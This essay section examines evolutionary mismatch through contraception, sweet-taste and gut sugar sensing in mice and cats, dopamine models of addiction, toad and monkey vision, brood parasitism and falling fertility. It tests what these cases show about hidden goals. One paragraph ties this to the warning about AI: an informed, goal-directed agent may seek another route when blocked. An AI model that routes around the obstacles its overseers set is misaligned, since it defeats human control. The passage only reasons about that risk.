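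Contraceptive use itself meets all three tests. Couples stop using contraception when they decide they want a baby. If they learned that their pills were fakes, they would stop taking them. If one method is unavailable or has bad side effects, they look for another. A fixed response to a cue would not change in all these ways.

These tests show most clearly that people have a goal of avoiding pregnancy. The evidence about sex is a little less direct. People arrange to be alone together, travel to see each other and make plans days ahead, which suggests that they want something from sex, but it could be pleasure, closeness or a partner's happiness. Their use of contraception doesn't show which of these goals they have, because they can still pursue all three while using it.

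Being informed is not enough on its own, though. Cofnas distinguishes mismatches in which an organism misrepresents its surroundings from those in which it represents them correctly but its usual response no longer works. Human behaviour can be hard to place in this scheme. People seem to develop sexual aversion to siblings through cues such as growing up in the same home. Relatives separated at birth who meet as adults often feel strongly attracted to each other, although they know they are related, while people who grew up with adopted siblings are typically averse to sex with them. Knowing who is a relative apparently has little effect on the mechanism behind the attraction.

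Sexual desire in people who use contraception may likewise not depend on whether conception is possible. But their behavior is strong evidence of a goal because they also plan, choose between methods and change what they do when their aims change.

Researchers can disagree about what informed people are doing, too. About half of people who play an anonymous game only once cooperate with their partner, although they would earn more by not cooperating. Satoshi Kanazawa suggests that our ancestors never dealt with anonymous strangers, so part of the mind still responds as if the players will deal with each other again, even though they know they won't. A simpler explanation is that many people want to be fair. If so, they are successfully pursuing a goal.

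A moth's circling around a lamp is not enough to show that the moth has a goal. The moth might want light or something that light used to indicate, or it might only be steering by the brightest thing in view. It doesn't choose among lamps according to a plan, and nobody can explain to it what a lamp is. Experiments might still show that moths have goals.

### Why it matters which kind of case one counts

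Moths at lamps and couples on the pill both behave in ways that used to serve reproduction and no longer do, so writers who want to show how common hidden goals are can list them together. But such behaviour may also come from an animal that can no longer recognize what it needs, or from a routine response that is no longer useful. It is good evidence that an agent wanted something other than what selection rewarded only if the agent understands the new option and still takes it. Step 5 of the argument from new options, which says that the old behaviour had not revealed what people wanted, relies on evidence from such informed choices.

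Adding mayflies, beetles and wasps to the list therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is. They support the claim that behaviour shaped in one setting often fails in another, which few people dispute. Nearly all the evidence for the claim about goals may come from contraception, which is a single case from an unusual species. A critic who objects that insects may not have goals has found a weakness in the list, although the objection does not apply to the human case.

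Mixing the cases also makes it harder to predict what an animal or agent will do next. An animal that has made a mistake will change its behaviour if it can learn the truth. An animal that runs a fixed routine won't be helped by better information, but it is also unlikely to find a way round an obstacle. An agent that has a goal and already knows the facts may well look for another route if someone blocks its way. The warning about AI is mainly about this last kind of agent, so a moth that can't get away from a lamp is weak evidence for it.

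## Predicting responses to sugar, sweeteners and drugs from the mechanism

Suppose two observers have watched a group of people eat for years, but only one knows what the people's taste cells respond to. That observer should be better at predicting how the group will respond to a new food. Sugar is a good case for measuring how much this knowledge helps, because biologists know a lot about how people taste it and chemists have made many sweet substances that no human ancestor ate.

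People like sugar from birth. Sapiens' *Is a "Sweet Tooth" Genetic?* explains that a forager who could taste sweetness could judge the calories in a plant with one bite. But the tongue's sweet receptor, a pair of proteins called T1R2 and T1R3, responds to molecules that fit it, not to calories. Sugars fit, and so does sucralose, which supplies no energy. According to *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*, mice that lack the gene for either protein show no preference for sucralose or for two other calorie-free sweeteners, saccharin and acesulfame K.

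An observer who had only watched people eat fruit could not have known whether they were responding to the sugar's energy or to the shape of its molecules, because fruit provides both. Knowing about the sweet taste receptor would let the observer test whether a new molecule activates it and predict whether people would find that molecule sweet.

### Why cats ignore sugar

*Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats do not distinguish sugar water from plain water in choice tests. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) gives the probable reason. The cat's gene for T1R3 looks normal and is active in its taste buds, but its gene for T1R2 is missing 247 base pairs of DNA, which garbles the instructions that follow and ends them early. Li and colleagues found the same deletion in six more domestic cats, a tiger and a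 cheetah, and could not detect any T1R2 protein in cats' taste buds.

A record of what wild cats eat would not have shown whether they like sugar, because they eat meat and rarely come across sweet food. Belonging to the order Carnivora doesn't settle it either, since dogs belong to it too and like sweet things. The broken gene lets us predict that a cat will ignore sugar and also sweeteners that no cat has ever encountered. Biologists already knew how cats behave, so for them the gene explained the behavior rather than predicting it. But lions have the broken gene too, and they show no preference for any of the sugars or sweeteners that researchers have offered them.

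Other species show that a forecast from one gene can fail. Hummingbirds live mainly on nectar, although birds appear to have lost the gene for T1R2 long ago, and that loss alone would suggest they are as indifferent to sugar as cats. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* explains that hummingbirds detect sugar with a different receptor, which in other animals detects amino acids. Diet doesn't reliably predict whether a species has the gene intact, either. *A Matter of Taste* notes that the ferret and the Canadian otter eat meat but have an intact T1R2 gene.

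### Mice that cannot taste sugar but choose it

Predictions based on the sweet taste receptor also fail for mice. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice without a protein that taste cells need to signal sweetness. These mice still came to prefer sugar water, and drinking it made their brains release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose. Scientific American reports that normal mice drank more sucralose solution than water, while the mice without the protein did not.

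In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave normal mice one bottle of glucose and one of the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Within 48 hours they were drinking almost only glucose, although artificial sweeteners can bind to the tongue's sweet receptor far more tightly than sugar does. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

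The signal starts in the small intestine, where a protein called SGLT-1 carries glucose into cells of the gut wall. The vagus nerve then relays it to a group of neurons in the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues silenced those neurons, mice still chose both glucose and the sweetener over water, but never learned to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

| Choice | Forecast from the tongue's receptor alone | What the mice chose after two days |
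|---|---|---|
| Normal mouse, glucose or an equally attractive sweetener | No preference | Glucose |
| Sweet-blind mouse, sugar or sweetener | No preference | Sugar |
| Mouse with the brainstem neurons silenced, glucose or sweetener | No preference | No preference |

Tan and colleagues also offered mice a choice between grape and cherry drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and then laced the less sweet drink with a chemical that artificially activated the circuit's brainstem neurons. That drink's share of the mice's choices rose from 18% to 61%. In mice whose neurons did not respond to the chemical, it rose only from 19% to 21%. Anyone who knew the circuit could have predicted the new preference, but someone who knew only the mice's past choices would have expected them to keep choosing the sweeter drink.

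These experiments seem to complicate the sucralose example in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because mice, at least, evolved a second check that sweeteners fail. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, two groups of control mice preferred sucrose to sucralose, with preference ratios of 77% and 82%. Tan and colleagues think such a circuit may explain why four decades of artificial sweeteners have done so little to reduce people's sugar consumption, though price and habit could also be responsible. People who choose sucralose often do so to avoid calories, which makes them more like couples using contraception than like animals fooled by a taste.

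How far the mouse results apply to people is uncertain. Charles Zuker, who led the research, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that he believes people have essentially the same pathway. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) reports that sugar made gut tissue from a single human donor release glutamate, the messenger on which the preference depends in mice, and that sucralose did not. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a 2026 review, warns that the rodent experiments do not establish what determines children's food choices.

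### What exactly does the gut detect?

Researchers disagree about what triggers the gut signal. De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice were responding to calories. Tan and colleagues concluded that the gut recognizes the glucose molecule itself. Their mice also learned to prefer a form of glucose that SGLT-1 carries but the body cannot burn, and did not learn to prefer fructose, which has calories but does not use SGLT-1.

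*Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018) suggests instead that burning the sugar matters. Researchers paired flavours with stomach infusions of either real glucose or the unburnable form, and mice much preferred the flavours paired with real glucose. Only real glucose raised dopamine when infused into the vein from the gut to the liver. The results may be compatible. Tan and colleagues compared the unburnable form with a sweetener, so even a weak signal could have made mice prefer it, whereas the earlier experiment compared it with glucose. SGLT-1 may be enough to start a preference, and burning the sugar may strengthen it.

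Tan and colleagues suggest making a sweetener that activates both the tongue and the gut circuit, in the hope that it would satisfy people's appetite for sugar. If the gut responds only to the molecule, this should work well. If burning glucose adds a separate signal, people may still want sugar. Either way, people should prefer the new sweetener to today's.

Sucralose and acesulfame K in the gut both made the vagus nerve fire in Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, although Tan and colleagues had found almost no response to acesulfame K in the neurons that responded to glucose. Buchanan and colleagues traced the difference between sugar and sucralose to the messengers that gut cells use, which are glutamate for sugar and a different type for sucralose. An observer who knew only that both substances excite the nerve would again have predicted wrongly.

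### When sugar rationing ended

It is easier to predict whether people will eat more sugar when they can get it. According to Tan and colleagues, the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. In Britain, consumption rose suddenly from about 40 to about 80 grams a day after sugar rationing ended in September 1953.

Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) used this date as a natural experiment in *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life protected against chronic disease*. They compared the later health of people conceived or born shortly before rationing ended with that of people conceived shortly after. Those who had spent their early life under rationing had about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20% lower risk of high blood pressure. Among those who did get these diseases, diabetes began about four years later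 and high blood pressure about two years later.

This is better evidence of harm than a comparison of people who choose to eat much or little sugar, because people don't choose when they are conceived. But the study concerns sugar in the womb and infancy, not in adult diets, and both diseases usually appear after people have had their children. It therefore shows that early sugar damages health, but not that sugar lowers fitness, which is the test for a mismatch.

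### A drug that is always better than expected

The most important mechanism for predicting responses to drugs is learning. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected, stay at their normal rate when it is as expected, and fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Researchers call the difference between the actual and expected reward a prediction error. An animal can learn from this error by raising its estimate of the value of whatever led to the reward when the reward is better than expected, and lowering that estimate when the reward is worse.

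In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish asked what would happen to such a learner if a drug raised dopamine directly. Leaving out his discount for delay, the prediction error for a natural reward is

δ = R + V(next) − V(now),

where R is the reward, V(now) is the value the learner gives to its present situation, and V(next) is the value of the situation it enters. After each experience, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now). Once V(now) is correct, δ is zero and learning stops. For a drug, Redish added a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

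δ = the larger of R + V(next) − V(now) + D and D.

The error can no longer fall below D, so the value of the situation that leads to the drug keeps rising. Suppose that food and a drug both give a reward of 1, that nothing of value follows either, and that the learner adds a tenth of each error to its estimate of value. The value of food approaches 1 and stays there. If D is 0.025, the figure in Redish's simulations, the value of the drug passes 1 at the 36th dose and then rises by 0.0025 with every further dose. It would overtake an alternative worth 1.5 at the 236th dose.

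The model makes predictions that nobody could make from a record of a user's first few doses. Users should respond to higher prices and better alternatives, but less and less as they take more of the drug. Paying people to stay off a drug should therefore work best early on. Once a user has learned that a cue precedes cocaine, dopamine should surge twice, at the cue and again when the drug arrives, which matches an existing result in rats.

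In an effect called blocking, an animal that has already learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that dopamine neurons follow the same rule and do not react when food fails to follow a blocked cue. Redish's sharpest prediction was that cocaine would not show blocking, since it should always seem better than expected. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found blocking with cocaine as well.

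Redish had written that the test of such a theory is whether its predictions come true, and this prediction did not. He had also called it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value rises without limit, since the body adapts. In a second version of the model, dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose, which kept all values finite and left the main results much the same. The general prediction that experience makes a drug harder to give up may therefore hold even though the original mechanism is wrong in an important detail.

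### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain handles "wanting" and "liking" separately. Changing an animal's dopamine strongly affects how hard it works for a reward, but does not change its reactions of pleasure. On their view, dopamine makes a reward and its cues attractive, so a person may be strongly drawn to a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

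Redish says the values in his model are closer to wanting than to liking. They do not fully match wanting, because wanting can also change without new learning. The model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) combines what an animal has learned about a cue with the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. Predicting how strongly a cue will attract an animal therefore requires knowing its present state, such as hunger, as well as its past rewards.

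This distinction limits what we can infer about people's goals from their choices. The Efe who spent eleven hours getting a half-day's supply of tobacco and cannabis clearly wanted the drugs, but Bailey's account of their journeys cannot show how much they enjoyed them or whether they would have preferred to want them less.

### Drugs that evolved as poisons

*Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) argues that plants make nicotine, cocaine and morphine to poison the animals that eat them, so it seems odd that these drugs would be rewarding. Tobacco plants altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf area to herbivores as unaltered plants. This is an objection to the usual evolutionary account, that drugs "hijack" the brain's reward system. On that account, the system evolved to reinforce eating, mating and other useful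 behaviour in a world without drugs, so it had no defence against them.

Sullivan and colleagues also doubt that drugs are new. The human liver has enzymes that break down plant toxins, including common drugs. If people had gone a long time without exposure to such toxins, harmful mutations should have built up in the genes for these enzymes, as they have in the cat's T1R2 gene. Instead, the genes show signs that selection has kept them working. People in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey often carry extra copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and khat, which contains amphetamine-like compounds, is native to north-east Africa.

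First experiences with drugs are also a problem for the hijack account. New smokers typically feel sick, which is an appropriate response to a poison, yet some go on to take up smoking. Someone who knew only that nicotine is toxic would have predicted that people would avoid it, and someone who knew only that it raises dopamine might have expected them to enjoy it at once.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to use some toxins against parasites. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars grow less efficiently on a diet with nicotine, but those already infested by a parasitic wasp do better with it, presumably because nicotine harms the wasps more. Farmers still treat worms in livestock with tobacco. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'* (Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan, 2013) develops the idea into a theory that the brain regulates how much toxin people consume according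 to its harms and benefits. The theory implies that people with more worms should be keener on nicotine, which researchers could test.

The enzymes are good evidence that human ancestors regularly ate plant toxins, but weaker evidence that they took drugs as people do now, since a little nicotine or opiate in bitter leaves is very different from a cigarette or an injection. Sullivan and colleagues reply that people could have chewed and smoked concentrated drugs for more than 100,000 years, but this is conjecture. They accept that heroin may be a real mismatch, because it may be far more pleasurable than anything in ancestral environments. However, they think it is a poor basis for a general theory of drug use, because 0.2% of people in the 2004 American survey they cite used heroin, while 34% used tobacco.

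Alcohol is a clearer case of an old substance in a new form. In *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees* (2025), Maro and colleagues found that the ripe fruit chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Ivory Coast averaged about 0.3% alcohol by weight. Because the animals eat around 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day, they probably take in about 14 grams of alcohol, as much as an American standard drink contains. The measurements show that apes can consume alcohol every day, but not that they seek it out. People can now swallow the same amount in seconds, without the fruit. Because the dose and speed have changed, a long history with fermenting fruit gives limited help in predicting how people will respond to whisky.

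### Forecasts from neurons

In most of these cases, researchers knew the behaviour before they looked for the mechanism. Vision research allows stricter tests, because an experimenter can make almost any image and record how neurons respond to it.

The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed moving cardboard shapes to toads. The toads hunted a narrow strip when it moved lengthwise, like a worm. They mostly ignored the same strip when it stood on end and moved sideways, and they ducked or turned away from large shapes. Ewert found neurons in the toad's midbrain that fired more for the worm-like strip than for the upright one. Other neurons, further forward in the brain, responded to large or upright shapes and seemed to inhibit the hunting response.

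If the second group of neurons restrains hunting, a toad without them should hunt things it would normally avoid, which nobody could have predicted by watching healthy toads. After Ewert damaged that area, toads snapped at upright strips and large moving objects too. He could also make a toad turn towards empty space, as if towards prey, by stimulating the midbrain electrically. But the forecasts depended on earlier tests with dummies that showed which shapes mattered to toads. Toads might still have responded unexpectedly to a shape that differed in some way he had not tested.

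Ponce, Xiao and colleagues avoided choosing the features themselves in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences* (2019). They recorded from neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to complex objects, and let the firing of those neurons guide the making of images:

1. A neural network that can generate many kinds of image produced a first set of meaningless textures.
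2. The monkey looked at them while electrodes recorded how strongly a neuron fired.
3. A program kept the codes for the most effective images, recombined them and made small random changes.
4. The network turned the new codes into new images, and the cycle began again.

After many rounds, the images made neurons respond more strongly than large sets of natural photographs did. Some looked like distorted faces or bodies, and others like nothing familiar. The more a new picture resembled a neuron's evolved image, the more strongly the neuron tended to respond to it, so the evolved images could also be used to predict responses to pictures the monkey had not seen.

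The search worked only because the researchers could show the monkey thousands of images and measure the neuron's response to each. Like Tinbergen, they learned what made it respond most by testing artificial objects, not by deducing it from the neuron's wiring or history. A neuron's firing is also not a choice, and the experiment doesn't show that a monkey would work to see these images or like them better than a photograph of fruit.

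### What each kind of knowledge is good for

An observer may want to predict whether an animal will approach or avoid a new option, how strongly it will respond, and which particular object it will choose. The kinds of knowledge below are listed from least to most useful.

| What the observer knows | Approach or avoid? | How strongly? | Which object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices only | A guess from resemblance to old options | Little basis for a forecast | Little basis for a forecast |
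| The sensor, such as the sweet receptor | Often right at first, but can fail with experience | A rough guess at first | Which molecules will taste sweet, but not which the animal will settle on |
| The sensor, the signals that follow and the way the animal learns | Usually right, if no important part is missing | Which way it will change with experience, but seldom how much | The likely winner among options that the observer can list |
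| Measured responses to many artificial stimuli | Right for stimuli like those tested | Good within the tested range | Sometimes good enough to build a very effective object |

The direction of a response is the easiest part to predict, and the particular object that will produce it is the hardest. The strength of the response usually has to be measured, because it depends on the dose, the alternatives and the animal's state. It can also peak outside the range of past experience, as in peak shift. Even complete knowledge of the tongue and gut would only help an observer compare foods that somebody had already thought of. Predicting that people would invent ice cream also requires knowledge of cooking and trade.

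The observer also needs to know when their account of the mechanism is missing a part, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet. The tongue's sweet receptor explained why people like sucralose and why cats ignore sugar, so a biologist who knew only about the receptor had good reason to rely on it for predictions. But mice that could not taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar, which showed that the preference does not depend on the receptor alone.

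## How far learning and culture explain contraception and small families

People could taste sucralose as soon as chemists made it, because they already had a receptor that fit its molecules. The argument from new options holds that contraception likewise exposed a drive people had already inherited. But some preferences are new. An animal may learn what to want from its surroundings, and people may learn it from one another. If that happened with contraception, earlier generations did not have people's present goals, even in hidden form.

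### Learning from the wrong chick

Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like, but they accept cuckoo chicks. In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), Arnon Lotem asked whether a host would benefit from learning to recognize its chicks too. Suppose a bird learned what its young look like from whatever was in its nest the first time it bred. It could recognize a cuckoo later if that first brood was its own, but if the first nestling was a cuckoo, the bird would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

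A simplified version of the calculation, for a bird that breeds twice while cuckoos take over a fraction *p* of nests, goes like this:

1. The bird gains from learning if it raises its own brood first and gets a cuckoo the second time. The chance of this is (1 − *p*) × *p*.
2. It loses if it gets a cuckoo first and its own brood the second time. The chance of this is *p* × (1 − *p*).
3. The two chances are equal, so it makes no difference how common cuckoos are. Learning pays only if a bird gains more by rejecting a cuckoo chick than it loses by rejecting its own brood.

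A bird gains little by rejecting a cuckoo chick once its own brood is dead, so learning to recognize its own chicks isn't worthwhile. Learning to recognize eggs is different because a parasitized clutch still contains some of the host's own. A bird that learned to treat every egg in such a clutch as its own might accept cuckoo eggs later, but it would not throw out its own eggs.

Lotem's unlucky warbler is hypothetical, and selection would probably have removed birds that learned this way. In *Ejecting chick cheats*, Grim (2011) doubts that the model explains much about real hosts. The model applies only to birds that have to learn, but in many species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs. Some Australian *Gerygone* warblers pick up live cuckoo chicks and throw them out. Grim's preferred explanation for why other hosts accept chicks is that birds good at removing cuckoo eggs seldom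 meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognizing one.

American coots learn to recognize their own young from the first chicks to hatch, and experimenters have made them learn the wrong ones. Coots often lay eggs in each other's nests. A clutch hatches over three to ten days, and the first three chicks are typically the parents' own, so early hatching is a useful cue. In *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasitic Chicks*, Shizuka and Lyon (2010) studied how parents use this cue by moving hatchlings between nests. According to Science News' *For coots, hatching order is crucial ID*, parents whose first chicks were foreign discriminated against their own young.

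*How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* calls this a template error, in which an animal compares what it sees with the wrong model. It wasn't a perceptual error, in which an animal can't tell two things apart, because the coots could tell the chicks apart. Shizuka and Lyon created the coots' dislike of their own young by changing which chicks came first. The coots had no such dislike before the experiment, which exposed only the rule by which they learn.

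### Drakes that court geese

Many young birds learn what a mate should look like from the birds that raise them, a process called sexual imprinting, and some never change this preference. Cofnas describes a mallard drake raised by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings. As an adult he flocks with mallards but courts greylags, because he learned about companions from his siblings and about mates from his foster mother.

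Fostering experiments can separate what a bird inherits from what it learns. In one, described in *Hybridization in geese*, Fabricius put greylag eggs in the nests of Canada geese. When the young greylags came back from their first migration, all 16 females paired with greylags, but 5 of the 19 males paired with Canada geese. Some of the other males paired with a Canada goose later, after losing a greylag partner, so the first pairings understate how much the males had learned from their foster parents.

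Ducks show a similar difference between the sexes. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* reports that males of at least five species imprinted on the species that raised them. Most stayed imprinted for life, no matter how unsuccessful their courtship was. Females were almost incapable of imprinting and responded innately to the plumage of their own species' males. Ducklings of these species never meet their fathers, so a young female would have no male to learn from.

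Someone who watches only mallard drakes raised by their own mothers cannot tell whether the drakes were born preferring mallards or learned to court birds that look like their mothers. This is the identification problem again, applied to how a preference develops. If a drake raised by a goose went on to court geese, that would show that the preference is learned. It would be wrong to conclude that ordinary drakes had wanted geese all along.

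### Small families before the pill

Human fertility has fallen nearly everywhere. *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that the average woman had almost five children in 1950. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the rate at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement level, the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run, is usually given as 2.1.

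Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility may already have fallen below replacement level. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate that the 2026 rate is at most 2.19 children per woman, while worldwide replacement takes about 2.20. They accept that such a small difference could be measurement error. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, so very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries.

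Modern contraceptives came too late to have started Europe's fertility decline. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates the start of the decline in most European countries to the second half of the nineteenth century, and France began decades earlier. The pill went on sale in 1960. Before then, couples relied heavily on older methods. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, writes that withdrawal and other natural methods have been critical in many declines, and that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction somehow. In rural Aragón, Spain, parents limited their families by stopping after a certain number of births. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* reports that their children grew up taller on average.

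Withdrawal and abstinence were old options, and when people start to choose differently among options they have always had, either their circumstances or their goals must have changed. Modern contraceptives still made a large difference, since they are more reliable than withdrawal and many don't depend on a man's cooperation. They explain how a couple can have an active sex life and two children, but not why the couple wants two children when their great-grandparents had six.

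Falling child mortality may explain part of the decline in births. A couple who had six children and lost three raised as many as a couple who had three and lost none, so births could fall without any change in the family size parents wanted. But lower mortality can't explain an average of one child.

Contraceptive use is also a poor guide to how many children people want. Colleran points out that in sub-Saharan Africa users often have more children than non-users, presumably because many want to space births rather than stop having children.

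### Why parents might want fewer children

The argument from new options relies on the explanation that people evolved to want sex and status, and that contraception cut the link between sex and children. Many evolutionary psychologists accept this explanation, but Colleran found almost no theoretical work that develops it into an account of fertility decline, and so set it aside. Most of the research belongs to two other traditions. According to *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, behavioural ecologists study how having fewer children affects a person's fitness, while researchers in cultural evolution study how a preference for fewer children passes from one person to another.

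The leading theory in the first tradition is that of the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He argues that selection made people strive for wealth and status and weigh the number of their children against these, because for most of human history the well-off had more surviving children. Modern labour markets reward long education, so parents can always spend more on each child, and every further child leaves less for the rest. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children no longer help to produce what they eat. Lower mortality also makes an expensive upbringing a safer investment. If Kaplan is right, people still strive for what they always did, and only changed conditions make that striving lead to fewer children.

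Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put more weight on competition for prestige and on who gets copied. People who compete for scarce positions, such as chief executive, often have to delay or give up having children. Those who succeed are visible, so others adopt their habits and values. A teacher with one child may likewise influence hundreds of other people's children. In Boyd and Richerson's model, a small difference in people's tendency to become "cultural parents", the people others learn from, was enough to make fitness-reducing behaviour spread.

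Colleran notes that this is hard to test, because people who copy a successful neighbour may be copying the small family itself, or copying the neighbour's long education and ending up with a small family as a by-product. Many later models also assume that high-status people have fewer children, so they can explain how low fertility spread but not why high-status people lowered theirs first.

Lesley Newson and her colleagues proposed that relatives talk about having children slightly more encouragingly than other people do, since relatives gain inclusive fitness from each other's children. In a village full of kin, even this weak bias, together with natural selection, can sustain a norm of large families. The norm gradually weakens as education, migration and work away from home bring people into more contact with non-relatives. One advantage of this theory is that it doesn't require anyone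 to want anything unusual. Its assumption about relatives is its weak point, because studies of how kin affect fertility give very mixed results, and a woman's relatives may have interests that conflict with hers.

Researchers have also modelled whether a preference for few children could spread even though selection works against it. Colleran reports that Kendal and colleagues found it could, provided that people learn a good deal from their peers and do not conform too strongly to the old norm. Borenstein and colleagues added contact between groups. In their model, a group with little education could adopt the preference from better-educated neighbours earlier than it would have in isolation. This may explain why fertility declines tend to reach neighbouring populations at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially where the neighbours share a language, ethnicity or religion.

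The most direct evidence comes from a study of 22 Polish communities where fertility had been high, *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014). As the average education in a community rose, its families converged on a smaller size, and the community's education had a larger effect than individual education did. This would be expected if women take their ideas about family size partly from the people around them. But a better-educated community probably also has different jobs and schools, which change what children cost. Studies of social networks have produced conflicting results on how much social learning matters for contraceptive use, and a 2013 comparison by Shenk and colleagues, which Colleran cites, found stronger support for economic models.

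### What small families gained in Sweden

Some researchers have suggested that small families are not a mismatch. If a few well-educated children pass their advantages on, their parents might eventually leave more descendants than parents who had many children. Testing this requires records of several generations. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses such records for 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and for all their registered descendants up to 2009.

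Children from small families did better at school and afterwards, even after adjustment for their parents' social position. The table compares this advantage with that of having parents in professional or other higher non-manual work, using effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Outcome for the child | One or two children in the family, compared with seven or more | Higher non-manual parents, compared with unskilled manual |
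|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Going to university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

A small family helped most when the parents were already well placed. The advantage faded over the generations, but some of it lasted to the great-grandchildren. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in the children's education, 1.1% in the grandchildren's and 0.3% in the great-grandchildren's.

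None of this led to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's fitness by multiplying the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, then adding up the results. Fitness rose roughly linearly with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84, and families of intermediate size had no advantage. People who grew up in families of seven or more had slightly higher fitness than those from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations. So in this cohort, parents of six generally left more grandchildren than parents of two.

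These people come from one part of one country, and the measure leaves out any help they gave to nieces and nephews. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that small families in a modern society reduce fitness, as a mismatch requires. It fits Kaplan's theory well, since the parents who had fewer children did have more successful ones, but it doesn't show that they had fewer children for that reason. Boyd and Richerson's account and Newson's also predict that low fertility reduces fitness. The Swedish data therefore count against the idea that small families increase fitness in the long run, but they don't show which of the three accounts is right.

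### How to attribute a case

A change in behaviour can come from an inherited drive, from what each individual has learned, or from culture, which here means what people pick up from one another. The following steps help to tell them apart:

1. Date the change. If it began before the new option existed, the option did not start it.
2. Trace who changed, and when. Compare people who knew someone who had already changed with people of similar means who did not.
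3. Compare groups that have the same technology but different customs.
4. Where possible, compare individuals with the same inheritance and different upbringings. Biologists can foster eggs. For people, the nearest equivalent is a study of migrants and their children.

| Evidence | If an inherited drive is responsible | If individual learning is responsible | If culture is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
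| Timing | Soon after the option appears | After individuals have had the relevant experience | Possibly before the option appears, or long after |
| Spread | Among everyone with access to it | Among those with the relevant experience | From people who have changed to those in contact with them |
| Groups with the same technology | Behave alike | Differ if their surroundings differ | May differ for generations |

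Fabricius's geese are easy to place. The males' choice of mate depended partly on who raised them, and the females' apparently did not.

The decline in human fertility is harder to explain. It began before modern contraceptives, so they can't have started it, but an inherited concern with status could have, if schooling and paid work made large families an obstacle to status. The decline spread along lines of language and religion, which suggests that culture played a part, although neighbours who share a language often share an economy too. Where contraception is still rare, the evidence on how it spreads can be ambiguous. If the few users in a district don't know each other, social learning may be unimportant there, or tradition may be strong enough to stop most people from copying them.

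The comparison between groups gives the clearest result. Old Order Anabaptists such as the Amish live in the United States, where contraceptives are easy to get, yet many of their communities have kept high fertility. They adopt some economic innovations from outside, but their norms block reproductive change. So access to contraception alone does not make people have small families. The Amish also end formal schooling early, which presumably makes a large family cheaper. But ending school early is itself one of their customs, so the economic explanation partly depends on the cultural one.

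Learning and culture are probably only part of the explanation. People's interest in sex is largely inherited and evidently survives when sex stops leading to children. The number of children they want depends much more on their economy and the people around them than on inheritance, though an inherited concern for status may also influence it.

### Goals exposed and goals created

Whether a new option exposed a goal or helped create one depends on what people would have done with the option earlier. One test would be to give a village in 1700 a reliable supply of the pill and change nothing else. If couples there soon settled on two children each, they already preferred small families and had lacked only the means, but if they used the pill to space six births, the preference came later. Nobody can run this test, but the Amish example suggests that many villages would have kept having large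 families.

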